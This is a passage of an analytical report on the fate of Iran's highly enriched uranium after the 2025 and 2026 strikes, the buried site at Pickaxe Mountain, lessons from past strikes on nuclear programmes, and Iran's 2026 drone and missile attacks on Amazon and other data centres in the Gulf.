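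| Enriched up to | Stock as gas, 13 June 2025 (kg of uranium) |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2,391.1 |
| 5 percent | 6,024.4 |
| 20 percent | 184.1 |
| 60 percent | 440.9 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the agency estimated the other 8 from how the plants had been running. News reports usually convert the stock into "nine or 10" bombs. Ten comes from dividing the uranium-235 in the stock, about 265 kilograms, by 25 kilograms per bomb. Nine is closer to the yield if the last enrichment step leaves behind uranium at 20 percent, as in the calculation above.

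Iran's larger stock of uranium enriched to up to 5 percent also matters, but less urgently, because producing one bomb's worth from it takes about 30 to 40 times as much enrichment work as starting from the 60 percent stock. If an attacker removed only the 60 percent material, Iran would therefore need a much larger plant, which would be harder to hide.

It is much less clear where the uranium went after 12 June. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. Satellite images showed trucks and bulldozers at Fordow from 19 June, three days before the American raid. Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a former American intelligence analyst, found it plausible that the trucks had carried uranium away. Jacob Kirkegaard of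 the think tank Bruegel suspected they were a decoy.

The images support a more ordinary explanation for the trucks. Stephen Wood of Maxar, the company that took the images, found that Iran had sealed the tunnel entrances with soil before the attack, and he believed some of the trucks had brought it. Nobody has published evidence that cylinders left. Trump's argument that Iran took nothing because the material was too heavy and dangerous to move is weak. Ynet describes the containers as roughly the size of scuba tanks, and the whole 60 percent stock weighs only about 650 kilograms, including the fluorine in the gas.

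The DIA thought Iran might have moved at least some of the uranium, but according to CFR, the agency concluded that Iran had moved most of it. Albright and colleagues report that by 19 November 2025, the IAEA had assessed that the uranium had not left the three sites, though Iran might have moved it within them.

Most of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, was the agency's first report to confirm that the complex had stored gas enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the tunnels appear to have survived the 2025 attacks and that the agency and Western governments believe much of the stock is intact.

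The Institute estimates, according to Ynet, that 265 to 287 kilograms may be at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. If Fordow has the full 80, Natanz has about 75 to 95. The Isfahan share is 60 to 65 percent, close to the "nearly 60 percent" of Iran's enriched uranium that American officials said in June 2025 was in the tunnels there. The two estimates may not be independent, and the Fordow figure has no outside confirmation. Ynet also says the IAEA estimated that all 440 kilograms were at Isfahan, but this misreads the February report, which gives that amount for the whole country and no separate figure for the tunnels.

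In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security listed three other places where the uranium might be: the new complex inside Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel site that Iran built near Natanz in 2007, and Fordow. It also complained that Grossi had told journalists more about the uranium's location than his agency had put in its reports.

An attacker or a negotiator would have to account for the uranium at every site, because the 80 kilograms that may be at Fordow would alone be enough for one bomb.

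Iran can probably reach some of the uranium. Albright and colleagues saw that the northern tunnel entrance at Isfahan was open in an image from 20 November 2025. The IAEA told Iran on 6 February 2026 that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, and asked to inspect. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can get to the stock through a narrow access point, and they keep the site under constant watch. According to Ynet, satellite images had shown no sign by the summer of 2026 that Iran had retrieved the uranium or resumed enrichment. But such images would not show people moving small cylinders inside a mountain.

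Iran therefore very likely had about 440 kilograms when the war began. Most of it likely survived, and it is plausible that more than half is still at Isfahan. Explosions may have broken some of the cylinders. Radiation outside the sites did not rise, which rules out a large release into the open but not a leak in a sealed tunnel.

### Seventeen months without inspections

Inspectors could settle most of these questions, but Iran has kept them out of every site that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its staff at the end of that month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

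Iran did allow inspectors to visit undamaged facilities, and by late February 2026 they had been to all of them at least once except one power station in the early stages of construction. The visits stopped when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station, most recently on 12 to 15 September. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025, but this omits the visits to other facilities that autumn and winter.

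In its latest report to member states, sent on 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which its guidelines require inspectors to verify every month. The agency called this a proliferation concern that Iran had to put right "with the utmost urgency".

The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, the additional plant Iran had declared the day before the war, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and a senior diplomat said its condition was also unknown. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels, as Albright and colleagues had also concluded.

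Iran told the IAEA in February that the plant had been attacked, but did not say whether it had contained uranium. The agency offered to examine the design documents in Tehran instead of at the site, but Iran did not arrange this. If the plant is in the tunnels and has working centrifuges, they could be in the same mountain as most of the uranium. There is no public evidence that Iran ever installed centrifuges there. In its letter of 12 June 2025, Iran said only that it "intends to establish" the plant.

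Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about the programme and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The fear of attack is reasonable, since the United States and Israel have struck Iran twice, and an inspector's report would also show an attacker where the uranium is. But secrecy also helps Iran, because neither its enemies nor its negotiating partners can be sure what it still has.

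Grossi had already told Iran in February that its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on the removal of threats. At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents access to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also warned that the agency had been without "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium for a year and a half.

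Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where nuclear material is, kept through visits, cameras and seals. Without it, inspectors who return will have to find and measure all the uranium again, and any shortfall will be hard to explain. Missing material might be under rubble, might have leaked from a broken cylinder, or might be in a place Iran has not declared.

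## What did Iran do afterwards, and do strikes stop such programmes?

Since June 2025 Iran has repaired little at the plants that Israel and the United States bombed, but it has built faster than ever at Pickaxe Mountain, the deeper site beside Natanz. As far as outsiders can tell, it has not enriched uranium since the strikes. In earlier cases, strikes usually destroyed equipment and sometimes set a programme back by years. It is much harder to establish how strikes affect a government's wish for a bomb, but in Iraq they probably strengthened it.

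### What Iran repaired and what it left

When the second war began in February 2026, Iran had made no significant effort to restore Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that satellite images still showed little movement at the three sites in July.

Most of the work that analysts did see was protective. In early February 2026, as negotiations with Washington opened under threat of attack, Iran buried the tunnel entrances at Isfahan in soil again, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. As in June 2025, the soil protected the tunnels but also kept workers out. Bulldozers can remove it, so a government that expects an attack and is in no hurry to use the uranium loses little by burying the entrances.

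Natanz may be a partial exception. Hilotin reports in *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* that the Institute has identified a hardened, partly underground structure at Natanz that appears intact. The Institute thinks Iran probably meant it to support large-scale enrichment. Nobody has shown that it is in use.

Iran probably left the halls alone partly because it could not repair them and partly because it expected Israel to bomb them again. The amount of digging elsewhere shows that Iran still had construction crews, concrete and money, so the main obstacle to repair may have been a shortage of centrifuges and conversion equipment.

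### Pickaxe Mountain

The tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain is just over a mile from the Natanz plant. Since mid-2025, Iran has put a security fence around the whole site and strengthened several tunnel entrances (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

The best evidence on the pace of work is a CSIS study, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026), which found more construction in 2026 than at any other point in the site's history. Hilotin adds that the study covered six years of images, and that workers had reinforced the access points, paved and extended the internal roads, and carried out excavated rock. These signs of surface activity do not show how much of the underground space is finished.

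The CSIS analysts also judged that the site was not operating as an enrichment plant, because they could not see some of the signs they would expect. Their absence is fairly good evidence against a large plant, which needs visible power and cooling equipment, but weaker evidence against a hundred or so advanced centrifuges, which might need only about 20 kilowatts.

Israeli intelligence claims that Iran has moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into Pickaxe Mountain, but CSIS analysts could not confirm this from images. When reporters asked President Trump about it in July, he answered, "They may have, we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). Iran says there is no nuclear activity there, and it has never let IAEA inspectors in to check.

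Estimates of the halls' depth range from about 80 to 145 metres, and none is a measurement. In 2023 analysts at the James Martin Center in California told the Associated Press that it was probably 80 to 100 metres. They relied on satellite data, including the size of the spoil heaps, the piles of rock dug out of the tunnels. Spoil heaps are good evidence of how much rock Iran has removed, but they provide little direct evidence of depth.

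The other method estimates the hall's depth from the shape of the mountain. An analyst subtracts the height of the tunnel entrance from the height of the ground above the presumed hall, assuming the tunnel runs level. The result depends on where the hall lies and whether the tunnel slopes, and outsiders know neither. The highest figures are best read as the greatest depth the mountain allows.

The difference between the depth estimates for Pickaxe Mountain hardly matters for conventional bombs, because both depths are far beyond the GBU-57's reach and an attacker would need a way in through a shaft or an entrance. It would matter for a nuclear weapon, because the National Research Council estimated that precise weapons of under 10 kilotons could reach 85 metres, which covers the shallowest estimate but not the deepest. Trump has said he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war, according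 to Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

### What the 2026 war hit

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, with much wider aims than in June 2025. Trump named four military objectives: preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon, destroying Iran's missiles and missile factories, weakening its allied armed groups, and destroying its navy. He also called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The Associated Press reports that the first attacks killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and concentrated on command posts, air defences, launch sites and airfields.

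Nuclear sites were a small part of the campaign because the June 2025 strikes had left few valuable ones to hit. CSIS saw a shift towards less central parts of the programme, such as administrative offices and research laboratories with both civilian and military uses. According to early reports, which CSIS could not confirm, the targets included Isfahan, the explosives-testing site at Parchin, and the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran.

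The evidence is better for Natanz, where the IAEA confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) also reported in October that the war had hit nuclear facilities, but did not name them. None of these attacks is known to have destroyed enriched uranium.

### Why Pickaxe Mountain was spared

The United States did not attack Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025 or in the campaign that began in February 2026, according to *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). American officials have not fully explained why, but there are several likely reasons.

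The first is that there may have been little inside worth destroying. Trump said in July that centrifuges there would mean nothing without uranium, and added, "We follow the material, that's where the action is." This fits the earlier arithmetic, since most of the 60 percent stock is probably at Isfahan.

Pickaxe Mountain is also a very difficult target. American planners had studied Fordow for more than 15 years before they sent bombs down its ventilation shafts, while Pickaxe Mountain is unfinished and no inspector has seen its layout. Trevithick's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (2026) describes "immense targeting challenges" and reports activity at a New Mexico test range that the Americans also used to prepare for the Fordow raid. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) cites a CNN report that the United States was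 developing the means to strike the mountain.

The GBU-57 is also scarce. In a report on B-2 raids against Iran's underground missile bases in 2026, The War Zone (TWZ) noted that each B-2 can carry only two of the bombs, and that their effect on a complex divided into separate compartments would be doubtful unless planners knew exactly where to place them.

Pickaxe Mountain had still not been attacked by early December. An interim ceasefire lasted only weeks before fighting resumed on 7 July, and months of relative quiet followed. Trump kept threatening the site, and on 2 November he said that attacking it would take "an hour". That is plausible for the raid itself, since the June 2025 bombing lasted about 25 minutes, but a raid's length doesn't show how much it destroys. On 26 November he said the United States would "definitely" hit the mountain if it resumed large attacks, but that the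 United States had seen no "real activity" there recently. Construction may have slowed since the CSIS study in September, or he may have meant nuclear work rather than construction.

By 4 December the United States was relying on a naval blockade, and Trump argued that it did not need to resume military action, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. He also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government.

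### Osirak: a delay, or the start of a programme?

Supporters of preventive strikes, which aim to stop a threat that may arise later, most often cite Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. Iran had attacked the site in September 1980 with little effect, but eight Israeli F-16s wrecked the reactor in minutes. Iraq never obtained a nuclear weapon, so it had none when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War that followed, sent the man who had commanded the Israeli air force in 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruins, with a note thanking him for making the Americans' job easier.

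The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources unavailable to earlier writers. She found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid. Some officials were interested in a bomb, but the work lacked direction and firm political backing. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors could have noticed an attempt.

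After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Within months the government freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist it had detained, and he went on to lead the work. By a widely cited estimate, the staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Iraq relied heavily on an old electromagnetic enrichment method that foreign intelligence agencies were not expecting. Braut-Hegghammer judges that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability.

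She does not call the raid a simple failure, because it closed off the plutonium route and pushed Iraq onto one that was slower and technically harder. Defenders of the raid accept this too, so the disagreement is about what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Saddam would have diverted plutonium from it in the 1980s, the raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years. If he had not yet committed himself to a bomb, there was no weapons programme to delay, and the raid helped to create one.

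Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about the state of the programme in 1981 is the strongest available, because it comes from the Iraqi side, but it cannot show what Saddam would have decided later. Iraq was already at war with Iran, a larger country, and that war might have led him to seek a bomb even without the Israeli raid. The timing of his order makes the raid the most likely trigger, but it was probably not the only cause.

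How the Iraqi programme ended is less disputed. American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in 1991 but missed much of the programme because planners did not know about it. Inspectors then found it and supervised its dismantling under a ceasefire that Iraq had accepted after losing the war.

### Syria: the best case for a strike

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. The following year American officials said it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

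Syria is not known to have tried again, which makes this the clearest success among the known strikes. But its programme had depended on one reactor and one foreign supplier, and it had no large workforce that could start over. Israel also did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that little had happened and left him under less pressure to retaliate or rebuild. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made a new reactor very difficult in any case, and it probably explains some of the success.

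American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor, but even here it was much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the building partly for that reason.

### What the comparative studies found

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses statistics on pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000 to study when governments attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. Attacks were more likely where the two countries had recently fought, where the country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and where their foreign policies diverged sharply. Governments attack when they feel most threatened by the prospect of a particular country having the bomb.

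In their second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether the attacks worked. For the known cases from the Second World War to the Syrian raid, they compared each programme's progress with what it might have achieved without the attack. Some strikes delayed a programme, while others had little effect.

The number of cases is small, and each comparison depends on a guess about what would have happened without a strike. The first study also raises a problem for the second. If governments attack the programmes that frighten them most, the countries they attack are likely to be unusually determined, and a programme that continues after a strike might have been hard to stop by any means. Counting successes and failures could therefore make strikes look less effective than they are. But attackers also prefer targets they can reach, such as a single exposed reactor,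 which would make strikes look more effective than they would be against a site like Fordow.

To cut off Germany's wartime supply of heavy water, the attackers had to destroy the stock already produced as well as the equipment that made it. Germany needed heavy water for its reactor experiments and got it from a plant at Vemork in Norway. Saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, but production resumed within months. American bombers attacked it that November. In February 1944, when the Germans tried to ship the remaining stock to Germany, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The United States and Israel have not managed to destroy both the equipment and the product in Iran.

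### Equipment, time and intent

People arguing about whether a strike "worked" often confuse three results. A strike can destroy equipment. It can delay the programme, for a period that depends on how quickly the country replaces that equipment and whether it has another route to the same goal. It can also make the government more or less committed to the programme.

| Case | Equipment lost | Time lost | Change of intent |
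|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | The reactor | Disputed; plutonium route closed | Probably hardened: a secret weapons programme followed |
| Syria, 2007 | The reactor | No known attempt to rebuild | Unknown |
| Iran, Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, some worn out anyway | Months at most | No sign of any |
| Iran, 2025 to 2026 | Probably most installed centrifuges | No known enrichment for 17 months; time to a bomb disputed | Unclear |

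Iran's intent is the hardest thing to determine. In February 2026 its negotiators seemed willing to bargain over the uranium. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the atomic energy organisation, publicly suggested diluting the 60 percent stock and letting the IAEA back into the bombed sites in exchange for full relief from sanctions. Oman, the mediator, said that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium. But Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi insisted that Iran would not give up enrichment, and Trump would not accept any. The third round of talks was on 26 February, and the attack began two days later.

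The first strikes may therefore have made Iran more willing to trade away its stock without changing its demand for enrichment, though sanctions and the American fleet offshore could equally explain the offer. After the second attack, Iran refused even to discuss inspections while the threats continued. Gulf News has reported that American intelligence considers Mojtaba Khamenei, the dead leader's son, more willing to build nuclear weapons. Iran has nevertheless told the IAEA that it has a "firm commitment" to resume its inspection duties when conditions allow. This evidence does not establish whether Iran has decided for or against building a bomb.

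CSIS also warns that if Iran's atomic energy organisation collapsed, its scientists might take their skills to other countries or to armed groups.

### Can an attacker keep a programme down?

Supporters of repeated strikes argue that no single attack needs to be decisive, because an attacker who controls the sky can come back whenever the other side rebuilds. Events in Iran since June 2025 give them some support. Iran has lost most of its air defences and left its known enrichment halls in ruins, and no one has detected any enrichment for longer than most of the estimates that put the setback in months.

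Grossi, the head of the IAEA, doubts that force can settle the matter. In a television interview in late June 2025, he said that Iran could have a few cascades running again within months and that bombing could not remove its knowledge or industrial capacity. Iran has not restarted a cascade, as far as anyone knows, and has reportedly chosen to dig in and wait. That does not disprove Grossi's claim about what Iran could do. Iran's recoveries from Stuxnet and the 2021 blackout are consistent with his point about knowledge.

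Preventing a programme from recovering depends on finding each attempt to rebuild it. Suppose Iran made one attempt a year for ten years, and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of discovering and stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. It would be about 90 percent if the chance of stopping each attempt were 99 percent, and under 3 percent if it were 70 percent. These figures are only illustrations, and the chances would not really be independent, but they show that good intelligence matters more to this policy than heavier bombs, and that the policy becomes less likely to succeed the longer it has to last.

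The strikes have also damaged the attackers' best source of intelligence, IAEA inspections, which Iran now blocks at the bombed sites. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate, but the vote did not reopen the sites to inspectors. American and Israeli spies may make up for some of the lost information, and the detailed knowledge behind the raids suggests they are very good, but they would still have to find an enrichment plant that might fit in a large room.

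The other objection is that attacks lead the defender to dig deeper. Iran had about eight metres of cover at Natanz and 80 to 100 at Fordow, and it began Pickaxe Mountain, which may be deeper still, after the 2020 explosion. Adding 70 metres of cover is fairly cheap for the defender, but an attacker cannot add 70 metres to the reach of a conventional bomb at any price. On a mountainside that rises at 30 degrees, the defender gains that cover by running a level tunnel about 120 metres further in, which means removing less than 6,000 cubic metres of rock if the tunnel is six metres wide and eight high.

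Iran appears to be building another deep underground site near Behjatabad, about halfway between Isfahan and Natanz. *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) traces the start of the work to January 2026 and finds that it continued through the war. Lair estimates that the tunnels could be 150 metres deep, or 200 or more if they turn towards the centre of the mountain. Crews gave up on one face of the mountain after a few months, which he thinks was because of bad rock.

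However, Lair believes the site is a missile base, because its entrances and location resemble those of other Iranian missile bases. According to Cook, the Institute for Science and International Security says a "nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out". Lair's reading is better supported so far, since neither has pointed to any feature specific to nuclear work. The site is good evidence that Iran is responding to air attack by digging, but weak evidence about where it might enrich uranium.

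Iran's deepest sites are very hard to destroy once they are finished, but they are also slow to build and hard to hide. Iran has been working on Pickaxe Mountain for about six years and does not appear to be enriching uranium there yet. The site's entrances, roads and spoil heaps are visible from space throughout construction, and an attacker can hit the entrances even if it cannot reach the halls.

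As long as the United States and Israel are willing to keep attacking and Iran cannot defend its airspace, repeated strikes can probably stop Iran from running thousands of centrifuges. Strikes are much less reliable against a hundred centrifuges in an unknown tunnel, fed with uranium already enriched to 60 percent. A small plant like that is the quickest way to a bomb. Since the June 2025 strikes, Iran has had more reason to want a bomb, and there are fewer inspectors who could find such a plant.

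## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026?

Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A drone that struck nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran attacked Amazon's operations in Bahrain again in April and July, and American or Israeli forces reportedly hit two data centres in Tehran. Six months after the first attacks, Amazon's services in both Gulf countries had not recovered and some customers had permanently lost data. The Gulf sites were general cloud facilities, and none of the attacks is known to have stopped an AI project.

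### The attacks, and how good the evidence is

| Date in 2026 | Site | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Direct drone hits | Strong: Amazon's status reports |
| 1 March | Amazon site, Bahrain | Damage from a nearby drone strike | Strong for the damage, weak for the aim |
| March | Bank Sepah data centre, Tehran | Missile hit | Fair; the attacker is not certain |
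| 23 March | Amazon, Bahrain | Disruption after drone activity | Amazon confirmed the disruption but not a new hit |
| 1 April | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iranian strike and fire | Good: press reports and a Bahraini statement |
| 2 April | Oracle site, Dubai | Iran claimed a hit | Weak: Dubai denied it |
| 5 April | Sharif University data centre, Tehran | American-Israeli strike | Limited: one news agency |
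| 18 and 21 July | Telephone company's site hosting AWS, Bahrain | Iranian strikes | Good: conflict monitors, satellite images |
| 22 and 24 July | Amazon site at Zallaq, Bahrain | Iranian strikes | Good: conflict monitors, satellite images |

Amazon's status reports are the best evidence for the first attacks. According to an early entry, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, "objects" struck a UAE site at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time and started a fire. That was 4.30 p.m. in the UAE, yet RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* and a chronology from Georgia Tech both place the attacks before dawn. Later writers may have mistaken Pacific time for local time. On 2 March, Amazon blamed drones for the first time, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026).

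RUSI's analysts think Iran very likely aimed at the UAE sites, because its attacks in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. Two direct hits on the same company's buildings also make an accident unlikely.

It is much less clear that Iran aimed at the site in Bahrain. The Iranian news agency Fars claimed that Iran had targeted it, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). But Amazon described only a strike nearby, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the part of Iran's armed forces that claimed the later attacks, called its April strike in Bahrain its "first action" against such companies, according to *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (Xinhua, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Fars's claim, unless the Guards meant their first since threatening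 the companies by name.

On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain operations (Bensinger, *Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). Amazon's public status page had not changed since 3 March, so the company may have been referring to the earlier damage (w.media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026).

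The 1 April attack is better established. The Financial Times reported it, and Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian strike, according to Republic Bharat's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) wrongly dates the first attack in Bahrain to 30 April, eight weeks after Amazon had reported damage there.

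The Guards claimed three times to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain centre, on 2 April, 21 July and 24 July, so the word "destroyed" deserves little weight. They did cause damage in July, though. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, gives the four July dates in the table and attributes them to ACLED, a group that monitors conflicts. The site also reports that the strikes of 18 and 21 July hit a data centre that hosted AWS services and belonged to Bahrain's telephone company, Batelco.

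According to Loupia (2026), in *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, Bloomberg confirmed damage at two sites, Zallaq and Askar, by comparing photographs released by Iran's Revolutionary Guards with images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. CNN calls the damage extensive, but Drecksler (2026), in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, notes that the European images do not show how severe it is. Drecksler's caution is better justified, because Sentinel-2 images cannot show details much smaller than ten metres.

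There is less evidence for the attacks on Iran's own data centres. Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres* reports that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre run by the state-owned Bank Sepah. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* dates the strike to March.

On 5 April an American-Israeli strike hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology, also in Tehran. The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*, which relies on Turkey's Anadolu news agency, reports that the centre supported Iran's AI platform and thousands of other online services. The centre had the most direct connection to a national AI effort of any data centre attacked, but no public account establishes how badly the strike damaged it or whether the platform stopped working.

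CNN counts at least five data centres attacked by the two sides, one of them Iranian. Including the university, the total is at least six, with two each in the UAE, Bahrain and Tehran.

### Which services failed, and for how long

AWS divides its data centres into 39 regions around the world, including one each in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), every region has at least three "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centres. The zones are all within 100 kilometres of one another and have fast connections between them. If one building fails, others normally take over its work.

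In the UAE, the first attacks impaired two of AWS's three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. By 3 March, w.media had counted at least 25 disrupted services and 34 degraded ones across the UAE and Bahrain, including Amazon's main products for renting computers, storing files and running databases. According to Kahn, banking, payment, delivery and business software failed. The physical damage had only local effects, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world.

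Amazon told its customers to move their work to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia and to restore their data from backups stored outside the Middle East. A second zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed in April, which took the whole region offline (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). By July so little was left to disrupt that the new missile strikes had no visible effect on Amazon's services (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). Most customers had moved by September.

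Repairs have been slow. In early March Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged". On 11 September Reuters reported that the company's services in the region were still disrupted, in an article carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four days later Amazon announced that it could not restore any data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

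Work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been running normally in early March. Amazon said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, about nine months after the region went offline.

Backups in other countries protected most customers, but spare capacity within the same country often did not. Zones less than 100 kilometres from each other are far enough apart to survive a fire or a flood, but Iran could reach all of them. Relying on foreign backups is awkward for governments that want to keep their citizens' data at home. RUSI notes that Ukraine used cloud services to keep expanding its digital public services under Russian attack, and asks whether other countries' laws would let critical services move abroad in the same way.

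The length of the outage is a poor measure of how much damage the drones did. Iran was still attacking Bahrain in late July, so Amazon may have had little reason to rebuild there, just as Iran had little reason to repair halls at Natanz that Israel could bomb again. Amazon has not published the cost or extent of the damage.

### Iran's target lists and its reasons

Soon after the March strikes, Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and the chip designer Nvidia. CNN, apparently describing the same list, counts 29 technology sites in the region. On 31 March the Guards threatened a wider group of companies, including Apple, Meta, Intel, Cisco and Dell. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, counts eighteen companies in this group. All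 but two were American, and one of the exceptions was the Emirati AI company G42, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026).

Iran gave different reasons at different times. In March Fars wrote that the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In April the Guards accused the companies of espionage and called the attack retaliation for assassinations of Iranians. In July they said they were responding to American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026)). They also said Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

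The accusation of military use has some basis. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. American forces reportedly used Claude, an Anthropic AI model that runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war. But nobody has shown that any of this work ran in the buildings Iran hit. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether it did, so it thinks Iran had little confidence that the strikes would weaken American forces.

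RUSI proposes other motives that fit the evidence better. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, hurt companies that matter to the American stock market, and brought the war into ordinary people's lives. The July attacks support this reading. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since spring, so hitting it again probably did little harm to American intelligence, but it let Iran retaliate visibly for the strike on Darkhovin.

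The threat most relevant to AI came in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion computing cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. It should eventually draw one gigawatt and is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The video included a map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public at the time, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was right. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

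The threat fit Iran's case against the American companies, several of which are partners in the project. Reuters mentioned no damage to the campus in September, and the campus's first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026.

### What the attacks show about AI facilities

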